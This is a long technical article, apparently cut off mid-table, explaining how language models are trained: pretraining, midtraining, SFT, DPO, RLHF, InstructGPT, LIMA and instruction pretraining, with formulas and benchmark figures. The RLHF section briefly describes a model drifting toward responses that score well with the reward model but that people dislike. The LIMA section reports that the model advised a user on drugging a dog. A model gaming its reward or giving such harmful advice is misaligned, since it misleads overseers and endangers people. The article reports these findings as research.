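# Instruction Pretraining and Post-Training of Large Language Models

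## How a language model is trained in stages

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train the model in stages. The first and usually the largest stage is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Many developers now add a later stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller, selected mixture of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful and safe to talk to. The model before any post-training is called the base model.

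Because training happens in stages, developers must decide when a model should train on instructions with good responses (instruction data), worked solutions to problems, and examples of how to handle dangerous requests. They usually save this material for post-training, but a growing body of work moves some of it earlier, into midtraining or pretraining.

### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

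Pretraining took 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, program code and similar text. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and training lowers the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, the next-token loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A correct token adds nothing to the sum if its predicted probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The correct tokens come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything and this stage can use trillions of tokens.

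Midtraining used the same loss as pretraining but different text. About a third of its 100 billion tokens came from higher-quality web pages and PDFs, and most of the rest was mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, much of it synthetic. About 6 per cent was instruction data and 8 per cent was worked reasoning. The team ran this stage twice, with the data in different orders, and averaged the two sets of parameters. The model's score on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and its score on code rose from 29.8 to 39.7, although midtraining used less than 4 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, which included many long documents, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, and the mathematics score fell to 61.4.

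Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trained further on about 2.25 million example responses, most with long reasoning written by other language models. SFT teaches a base model, which otherwise continues the text it is given, to answer the user. The next stage was preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO), which used 200,000 pairs of responses, with one preferred and one rejected in each pair. The team built the pairs without human comparisons, taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. More SFT on the large model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but it could still learn from the contrast between those responses and poorer ones.

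The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on about 105,000 prompts. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A program scored mathematics answers by comparing the result with a reference answer, and scored code by running tests. Open-ended chat answers cannot be checked this way, so another language model scored them.

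| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After three weeks' more RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

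Every stage improved some abilities, and several made others worse. DPO improved chat and slightly hurt instruction following, while the long reinforcement-learning run did the reverse. Each column includes all the training to its left, so the table shows the effect of each stage only in this order. Finding out what the same data would have done at another point requires a second model trained differently.

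### Every token, or the response alone

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that developers usually mask the prompt, so the model reads it but only the response tokens count towards the loss. For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of Peru?" and the response "Lima." The loss calculation below treats each word and punctuation mark as one token and uses invented probabilities.

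| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Counts in pretraining | Counts in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.01 | 4.61 | yes | no |
| is | 0.30 | 1.20 | yes | no |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | yes | no |
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 | yes | no |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes | no |
| Peru | 0.01 | 4.61 | yes | no |
| ? | 0.80 | 0.22 | yes | no |
| Lima | 0.50 | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | yes | yes |

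Averaged over all nine tokens, the loss is 1.88, and about 95 per cent of it comes from the question, largely because the model could not predict which country the question would name. Averaged over the response alone, the loss is 0.46, and the model is trained only to answer. In both cases, the probability of "Lima" depends on the question. Training on every token also teaches the model to write questions, which is reasonable when learning from web pages but of doubtful use in an assistant.

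Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a textbook chapter, lists other practical differences between SFT and pretraining. SFT uses much smaller batches and wraps each conversation in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show who is speaking. In a long conversation, developers may train the model on every reply by the assistant or only the last.

Masking the prompt is a convention, and there is little evidence that it is the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets, testing 35 combinations of prompt and response token weights between 0 and 1. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never gave the best average score. Setting both weights to 1, as in pretraining, gave the best score for one of the fifteen pairs of model and dataset. The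 best combination beat the usual one by 6.55 per cent on average, but a developer could expect a smaller gain, because the best of the 35 was chosen using the same benchmarks that measured it.

The loss is also one way to define where pretraining ends. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the objective at each stage of a rerun of OLMo 2 1B, a smaller predecessor of Olmo 3: plain next-token loss in midtraining, loss on the assistant's tokens alone in SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. By that test midtraining is part of pretraining, and Ettinger and colleagues do count it as base-model training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat it as a separate stage that also includes the extension to longer texts. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the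 term has no standard definition. They require midtraining to keep some general text in the mixture, and call a complete switch to specialised text "continued pretraining". A claim that instruction data helps "in pretraining" can therefore refer to the first trillion tokens or to the last few billion.

### The learning rate and the weight of late data

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss (the gradient), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. For Olmo 3, it rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell slowly to about a tenth of that. It was reset to about 0.0002 for midtraining and then fell to zero.

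Another common plan, warmup-stable-decay, holds the learning rate constant for most of training, then lowers it sharply in a final decay phase. Large steps move the parameters quickly but also make them fluctuate with the noise in each batch, and smaller steps reduce that fluctuation. Kotha and Liang (2026) point out in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that the loss falls much faster during the decay than before it. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers commonly introduce their best data in this phase.

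Why should the position of a text matter at all, if the model sees it once either way? Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, start from the arithmetic of AdamW, the usual optimizer. At each step it adds an update and also shrinks all parameters slightly, by a factor that depends on the learning rate η and a constant λ. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, and update i has the weight

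cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

The factors in brackets favour late data, because fewer later steps shrink its contribution. If ηλ stays at 0.001, an update made 1,000 steps before the end keeps about 37 per cent of its original size. Early updates also lose influence because the rest of the network has since changed. The first factor works against data at the very end, when the learning rate is close to zero and a text barely changes the model.

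To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of training. The code-rich text worked best when it came before the drop, although the ordinary loss fell fastest after the drop. When the rate declines steadily to zero, the best position by their measure is shortly before the end. They use the same reasoning to explain why Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, gained nothing on a test of school mathematics from a final stretch of training on that test's own training questions.

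*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that such findings can reverse when the learning rate schedule changes. In its main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters, already pretrained on 200 billion tokens, was trained on 21 billion more, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. Starting the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but worse when the rate was constant. The lowest losses in all 19 sweeps came from keeping the rate high when the new text was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining training. The experiments scored small models on loss and used mathematics and code, so these percentages may not apply to instruction data in a large model. The dependence on the schedule probably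 does apply, which is a reason to distrust any comparison of "early" and "late" data that does not report the learning rate.

### Forgetting and replay

Later training can also undo earlier training, which researchers call forgetting. This is the main risk of teaching a model anything important in an early stage. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that SFT improved performance on the tasks it covered, but the model lost some domain knowledge and the ability to do some tasks it had previously managed.

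Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text. To a first approximation, one fine-tuning step changes the old loss by −η times the inner product of the old task's gradient and the new one's, where η is the learning rate. The model therefore improves at both tasks when the gradients agree, but gets worse at the old one when they point in opposite directions, and the harm grows with the distance fine-tuning has to cover. Midtraining can help by starting fine-tuning closer to its target. In their 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on school mathematics, the loss on web text ended at 3.134 after ordinary pretraining and at 3.018 when midtraining had mixed in 12 per cent mathematics.

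The standard remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data, or fresh text of the same kind, into the later stage. Kotha and Liang found that replay can also help the new task. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain (mathematics, code or instructions). With the right share of web text mixed into fine-tuning, the model did as well on the target as the standard method did with up to 1.87 times as much target data. The benefit shrank or vanished when pretraining had already included much of the target data. It also depends on the learning rate schedule. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, replay raised the target loss when the learning rate was constant.

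### What each stage costs

A simple rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the arithmetic of training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*CWM* (2025), the report on a code model, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find the gradients takes about four more, because the computer needs them for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. The rule leaves out the part of each token's computation that grows with the length of the text.

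A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens thus needs 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens needs about 1.9 × 10²⁰, which is 1/250 of that. Masking the prompt saves almost no computation, because the prompt still has to pass through the network. A trillion tokens is only 125 per parameter, while *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same fine-tuning run would need 1/2,500 as many operations as pretraining.

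However, the rule underestimates the computation used in post-training because it counts only one pass over the data. Developers repeat the later stages to find good settings, and in reinforcement learning the model has to generate text before it can learn from it. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days up to the end of base-model training and another 9 days for post-training, much of which ran on fewer processors. The team then continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, which took about 12 per cent as much processor time as pretraining.

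### What the choice of stage trades

The first problem is the supply of instruction data. The best-known instruction dataset in Olmo 3's midtraining pool held 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03 per cent of the number used in pretraining. Such a small share would have almost no effect, so including instructions throughout pretraining requires generating far more of them or repeating existing ones. Repetition helps only up to a point, which also depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that when the learning rate decayed earlier, the loss began to rise after fewer repeats.

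Changes take less computing and are easier to make in the late stages of training. Olmo 3's developers could try four learning rates for SFT, evaluate the results and choose a model in about two days. If a safety example turns out to be wrong, or a company changes its policy, developers can make the correction with a relatively quick new SFT run. Making the same correction in the pretraining mixture would take weeks of computing, and the alternative is to leave the mistake in and try to override it with later training.

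A model that has seen worked reasoning during pretraining may gain more from later training on it, and conduct learned alongside language may be harder to undo than shallow changes made at the end. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence on forgetting and on data introduced late in training weighs against them, since a model has the most time to forget what it learns early. Only experiments that follow a model through its later stages can show whether these benefits last.

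Those experiments are hard to make fair because moving data to another stage tends to change the number of tokens, the number of repeats, the learning rate and the masking all at once. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of worked solutions in Bengali mathematics, used the same problems and the same mask for both of its groups, so that only the form of the answer differed. When a comparison gives both models the same number of tokens, it matters whether that number counts all the tokens or just the instructions. Results can also depend on when the models are tested. Sun and Dredze found that extra pretraining could leave a base model's score on a task unchanged and still raise its score after fine-tuning, so testing only base models can miss a real gain.

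## InstructGPT and adding instructions after pretraining

InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, is a family of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI trained a finished base model on example responses, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more like those that people preferred. Adding instructions after pretraining became the usual order, which some researchers have tried to change by introducing instruction data earlier in training.

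GPT-3 could do many tasks but often failed to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. That is a reasonable continuation, because a web page with one writing assignment often has others. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) attributes GPT-3's failure to its training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely.

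### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce and label the data. For SFT, they wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and they had to write most of the prompts too, since GPT-3's customers rarely submitted plain instructions. OpenAI trained the model on this data for 16 epochs. Its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, but human ratings kept improving with further training, so next-token loss was a poor measure of how useful its answers were.

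It is easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from the SFT models. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

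Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, y_l is the rejected response, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even chance that a person would choose either response. If one response scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person would choose it is 73 per cent, and at 2 points higher it is 88 per cent.

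The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 per cent. The models had therefore learned preferences that extended beyond the contractors they were trained on, although all the contractors came through the same two suppliers and worked mostly in English.

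### The reinforcement learning objective

In the last stage the model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the parameters to increase this quantity:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E is an average, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model it started from. The first average is over the model's own responses, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data.

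The β term penalizes the language model for drifting from the SFT model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses 0.02 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14 from its reward. The reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, so without the penalty the language model can move towards strange responses that score well but that people dislike. Human ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

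During reinforcement learning, the γ term also trains the model to predict the next token on some of its original pretraining data, which is a form of replay. OpenAI added this term to repair a loss of ability that it called the alignment tax.

### The alignment tax

The scores below are for the models with 175 billion parameters, which received a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining term | Reinforcement learning with pretraining term |
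|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning on customer prompts lowered the model's scores by almost 18 points in reading comprehension and 13 in translation. Adding the pretraining term recovered most of the loss, but recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score stayed at 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3, and most of that drop had already happened during supervised fine-tuning.

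A stronger drift penalty would have been simpler, but it did not work. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value and measured drift from the original GPT-3. Some abilities still failed to recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The model also needed the old data, so OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response in reinforcement learning. Even then, doubling the length of the small model's training pushed its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 slightly below GPT-3's. So the size of the alignment tax depends on how long the later training lasts, and reinforcement learning runs have since become much longer.

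### What people preferred and what it cost

OpenAI trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Between models of 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 at all three sizes. A good prompt improved on plain GPT-3, SFT improved on prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved on SFT. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to these preferences.

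The comparison is fairer than many later ones because every model came from the same GPT-3 family. However, the test prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models, which probably favoured InstructGPT. The team repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Contractors who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each of two public instruction collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Both collections are large, but they consist mainly of academic tasks such as classification and short question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests.

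The compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

This small amount of training improved human ratings more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out with prompts. OpenAI's reason is that the procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new.

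### What DPO removes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is awkward to run. Besides the language model, PPO needs the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model to measure drift, and a network that predicts future reward. The language model also has to keep generating new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace most of this.

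They begin with the same goal, a high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The reference model π_ref is usually the SFT model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

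r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the expression for r into that loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

At the start, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can also fall when both responses become less likely, provided that the log-probability of the rejected one falls further.

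DPO thus removes the separate reward model and the need to generate text during training. It keeps the preference data and the SFT model, so the order of the stages does not change. In its basic form, however, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gives up the feedback that PPO gets on the model's current outputs. The DPO loss also has no pretraining term to protect older abilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

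### The case for training late

The most obvious argument for adding instructions after pretraining is that repeating a late stage takes little compute. OpenAI could have run reinforcement learning on its 175-billion-parameter model 60 times with the compute of one pretraining run, whereas developers usually have to test a pretraining mixture on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

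A single base model can also serve products that need different behaviour. A company building a filter for abusive language may want a model to write abusive examples, which a customer-service assistant should refuse to do. Ouyang and colleagues note that people disagree about how a model should behave, and suggest making versions of a model that different groups could adapt to their own values. If a developer builds one set of rules into pretraining, every product made from that base model inherits those rules.

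OpenAI also changed its priorities while developing InstructGPT. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but OpenAI wanted them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The trained model reflected the earlier priority. When researchers told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.40 for toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Correcting this meant collecting new labels and fine-tuning again.

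The hardest argument to answer is that collecting preferences about a model's own mistakes requires a model that can already write an answer worth ranking. The contractors ranked responses from OpenAI's own models, so the comparisons covered mistakes those models had made. As a model improves, its mistakes change, and a developer can collect new comparisons from the latest version. An early pretraining checkpoint cannot write such an answer, and even a finished base model often fails to. Developers can put preference data from other models into pretraining, but those data show those models' mistakes.

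These arguments are about convenience and control, and don't show how deeply post-training changes the model. Later work found that safety training after pretraining can be shallow, which is a reason to consider training at earlier stages despite the cost.

### LIMA and the claim that alignment is style

If post-training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a very small amount might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 15 passes over them took about a twentieth of a petaflop/s-day of compute.

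Crowd workers compared LIMA with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people.

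The win rates are weak evidence for so broad a claim. They count ties in LIMA's favour, and people still preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. The rival systems also had different base models, so the comparisons cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because both models had the same base. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples, yet people preferred LIMA. This suggests that the quality of examples matters more than their number. In tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ratings, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

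The strongest support comes from an experiment on conversation. Zhou and colleagues first trained LIMA without any dialogues, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. When they added 30 dialogues and trained it again from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model to converse, so it probably learned most of that ability in pretraining.

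The small training set worked less well for safety. With 13 safety examples in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It advised one user on drugging a neighbour's dog. Most of the test prompts asked for advice, plans and creative writing, where style has a large effect on ratings, so they could not show whether 1,000 examples would be enough for mathematics or code.

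### Training on answers without questions

Response Tuning tests more directly what a base model has already learned about instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2025) removed the instructions from three fine-tuning datasets and trained only on the responses. In the earlier example, the model would train on "Lima." without the question about Peru. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) studied the same idea and explains the logic. Ordinary instruction tuning fits p(y | x), the probability of a response given an instruction. Training on responses alone fits p(y), which describes what responses look like but not which response belongs to which instruction. If the model nevertheless follows instructions, it must have learned that connection before fine-tuning.

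To a large extent it had. People judged 90 per cent of answers acceptable from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with Response Tuning, and 84 per cent from the 2-billion-parameter version. An and colleagues also mixed in 100 to 500 refusals, without the requests that had prompted them. The models then refused dangerous requests at rates close to those of models trained on complete pairs, though they needed more examples to do so. The refusals explained the policy behind them, so they contained some information about the kind of request to reject.

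Pairing answers with questions in training still helped. An automatic judge preferred the 9-billion-parameter Response Tuning model to its instruction-tuned counterpart only 40 per cent of the time. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69 per cent of them after Response Tuning and 77 per cent after instruction tuning. In one case, the user wanted exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, with semicolons between them, but the Response Tuning model put the keywords first and used commas.

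The experiment supports the part of the hypothesis about instructions, but the base models' pretraining data complicates any argument about timing. The models date from 2024, and their pretraining probably included many questions with answers from sites such as Stack Exchange. So the result does not show that raw text alone teaches instruction following. The same result would be expected if developers had already been unintentionally including a weak form of instruction data in pretraining.

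### Where the style claim breaks down

Reasoning is the main difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that formatting and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) takes the similar view that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

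Part of the disagreement is about words, since the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. Let θ be the parameters of a model, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

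The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

Some of these limits are low. The base version of Olmo 3 32B solved fewer than 30 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised this to 72.2 per cent. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the base model must already have had the ability.

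But the same experiments show a limit on what base models could do. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4 per cent on GSM8K with any method the team tried, while the post-trained version scored 82.8 per cent. Post-training does make good performance reachable with far shorter programs, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise, but a 24-point rise in the best score is more than easier access to what the base model could already do. SmolLM3's post-training included the GSM8K training data, which probably explains some of the gain. Most of the study's experiments also used base models from before midtraining, and if this one did too, midtraining accounts for some of the gain as well.

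The hypothesis therefore holds up well for tone, format and the basic tendency to answer, but it is a poor general account of what post-training can add. Practice has also moved toward larger datasets. Manning puts the usual size of an SFT dataset at around a million prompts, a thousand times LIMA's, although small sets can still be enough for a narrow chat application.

### Whether post-training is still cheap

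OpenAI's figure of less than 2 per cent applied to procedures that mainly changed how a model answered. Training models to reason takes far more reinforcement learning, and by 2025 developers were increasing it quickly. At the start of that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still described the amount spent on the new kind of reinforcement learning as "small for all players". In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* put laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning well below what they spent on pretraining. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described the laboratories as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning and attributed major gains in capability to the increase.

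The highest estimate comes from the newsletter Signal to Noise, which in early 2026 put post-training at 80 per cent of the compute for training frontier models. If that is right, post-training now takes about four times as much compute as everything before it, whereas InstructGPT's post-training took less than a fiftieth of the compute used for pretraining. No laboratory has disclosed this figure, so the exact number may be unreliable. Better evidence comes from Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that reinforcement learning for this model used more compute than pretraining its base. The article extends the claim to frontier laboratories in general, but one coding model is not enough evidence for that. The share also varies widely between models. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, even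 with its three-week extension, took far less processor time than its pretraining.

Even an accurate share would understate the cost, because it covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that scaling up post-training requires extensive testing and high-quality data, which take time to design and collect. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

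SFT and DPO still take relatively little compute, but the long reinforcement learning runs behind the strongest reasoning models take much more. If SFT comes before such a run, a developer who wants to change the SFT data must either repeat the run or make the correction afterwards and risk damaging what the model learned from it. Some of the flexibility that made late training attractive in 2022 now exists only at the very end of the process.

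## Turning web text into instructions for pretraining

Researchers were training language models on collections of labelled tasks before InstructGPT. Google's T5, from 2019, treated every task as text in and text out, and its pretraining included translation, summarisation and question answering. For FLAN, in 2021, Google researchers instead introduced such tasks after pretraining. They rewrote dozens of datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a base model on them, and the model improved on types of task that were not in the fine-tuning data. Both projects relied on human-labelled datasets, which are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Later methods produce instruction data on the scale of pretraining by having a language model write questions and answers from ordinary web pages.

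### Adding questions to the page

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, to read a text and write questions and answers about it. The training examples came from existing datasets that pair a passage with tasks, such as reading-comprehension tests. The loss covered only the questions and answers, so the model learned to write those and not the passages. Cheng and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an instruction synthesizer.

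The synthesizer works in rounds. In the first, it reads one web page and writes about five question-answer pairs, each about 52 tokens long. In the second, it reads that page and its pairs, followed by a new page, and writes pairs in a similar style for the new page. The pretraining text keeps both pages together with their pairs, so a solved example comes before a similar task, as in a few-shot prompt.

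The raw corpus held 200 million web texts, or about 100 billion tokens. The synthesizer converted a fifth of these texts, 20 million in each of two rounds, into 200 million pairs containing about 10 billion tokens. The rest stayed unchanged. Cheng and colleagues also mixed in the synthesizer's own training data, 0.2 billion tokens repeated four times. They used the ordinary next-token loss on everything, including the questions. All their models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the new pairs replaced some web text.

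Many of the pairs are wrong. Human evaluators judged 75.5 per cent of a sample of answers accurate, and an evaluation using GPT-4 put the figure at 77.5 per cent. At those rates, between 45 and 50 million of the 200 million answers are inaccurate. One published example is based on an audiobook review in which the reviewer reports finishing the book. The synthesizer generated a question about why the reviewer did not finish it, with dislike of the narrator as the answer. Training on this example rewards the model for contradicting the preceding text.

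### Small gains from scratch

The table shows the base models' scores before any fine-tuning. The control in the third column mixed the synthesizer's training data into the web text without adding any new pairs.

| Benchmark | 500M, web text only | 500M, with existing task data | 500M, Instruction Pre-Training | 1.3B, web text only | 1.3B, Instruction Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
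| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 26.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
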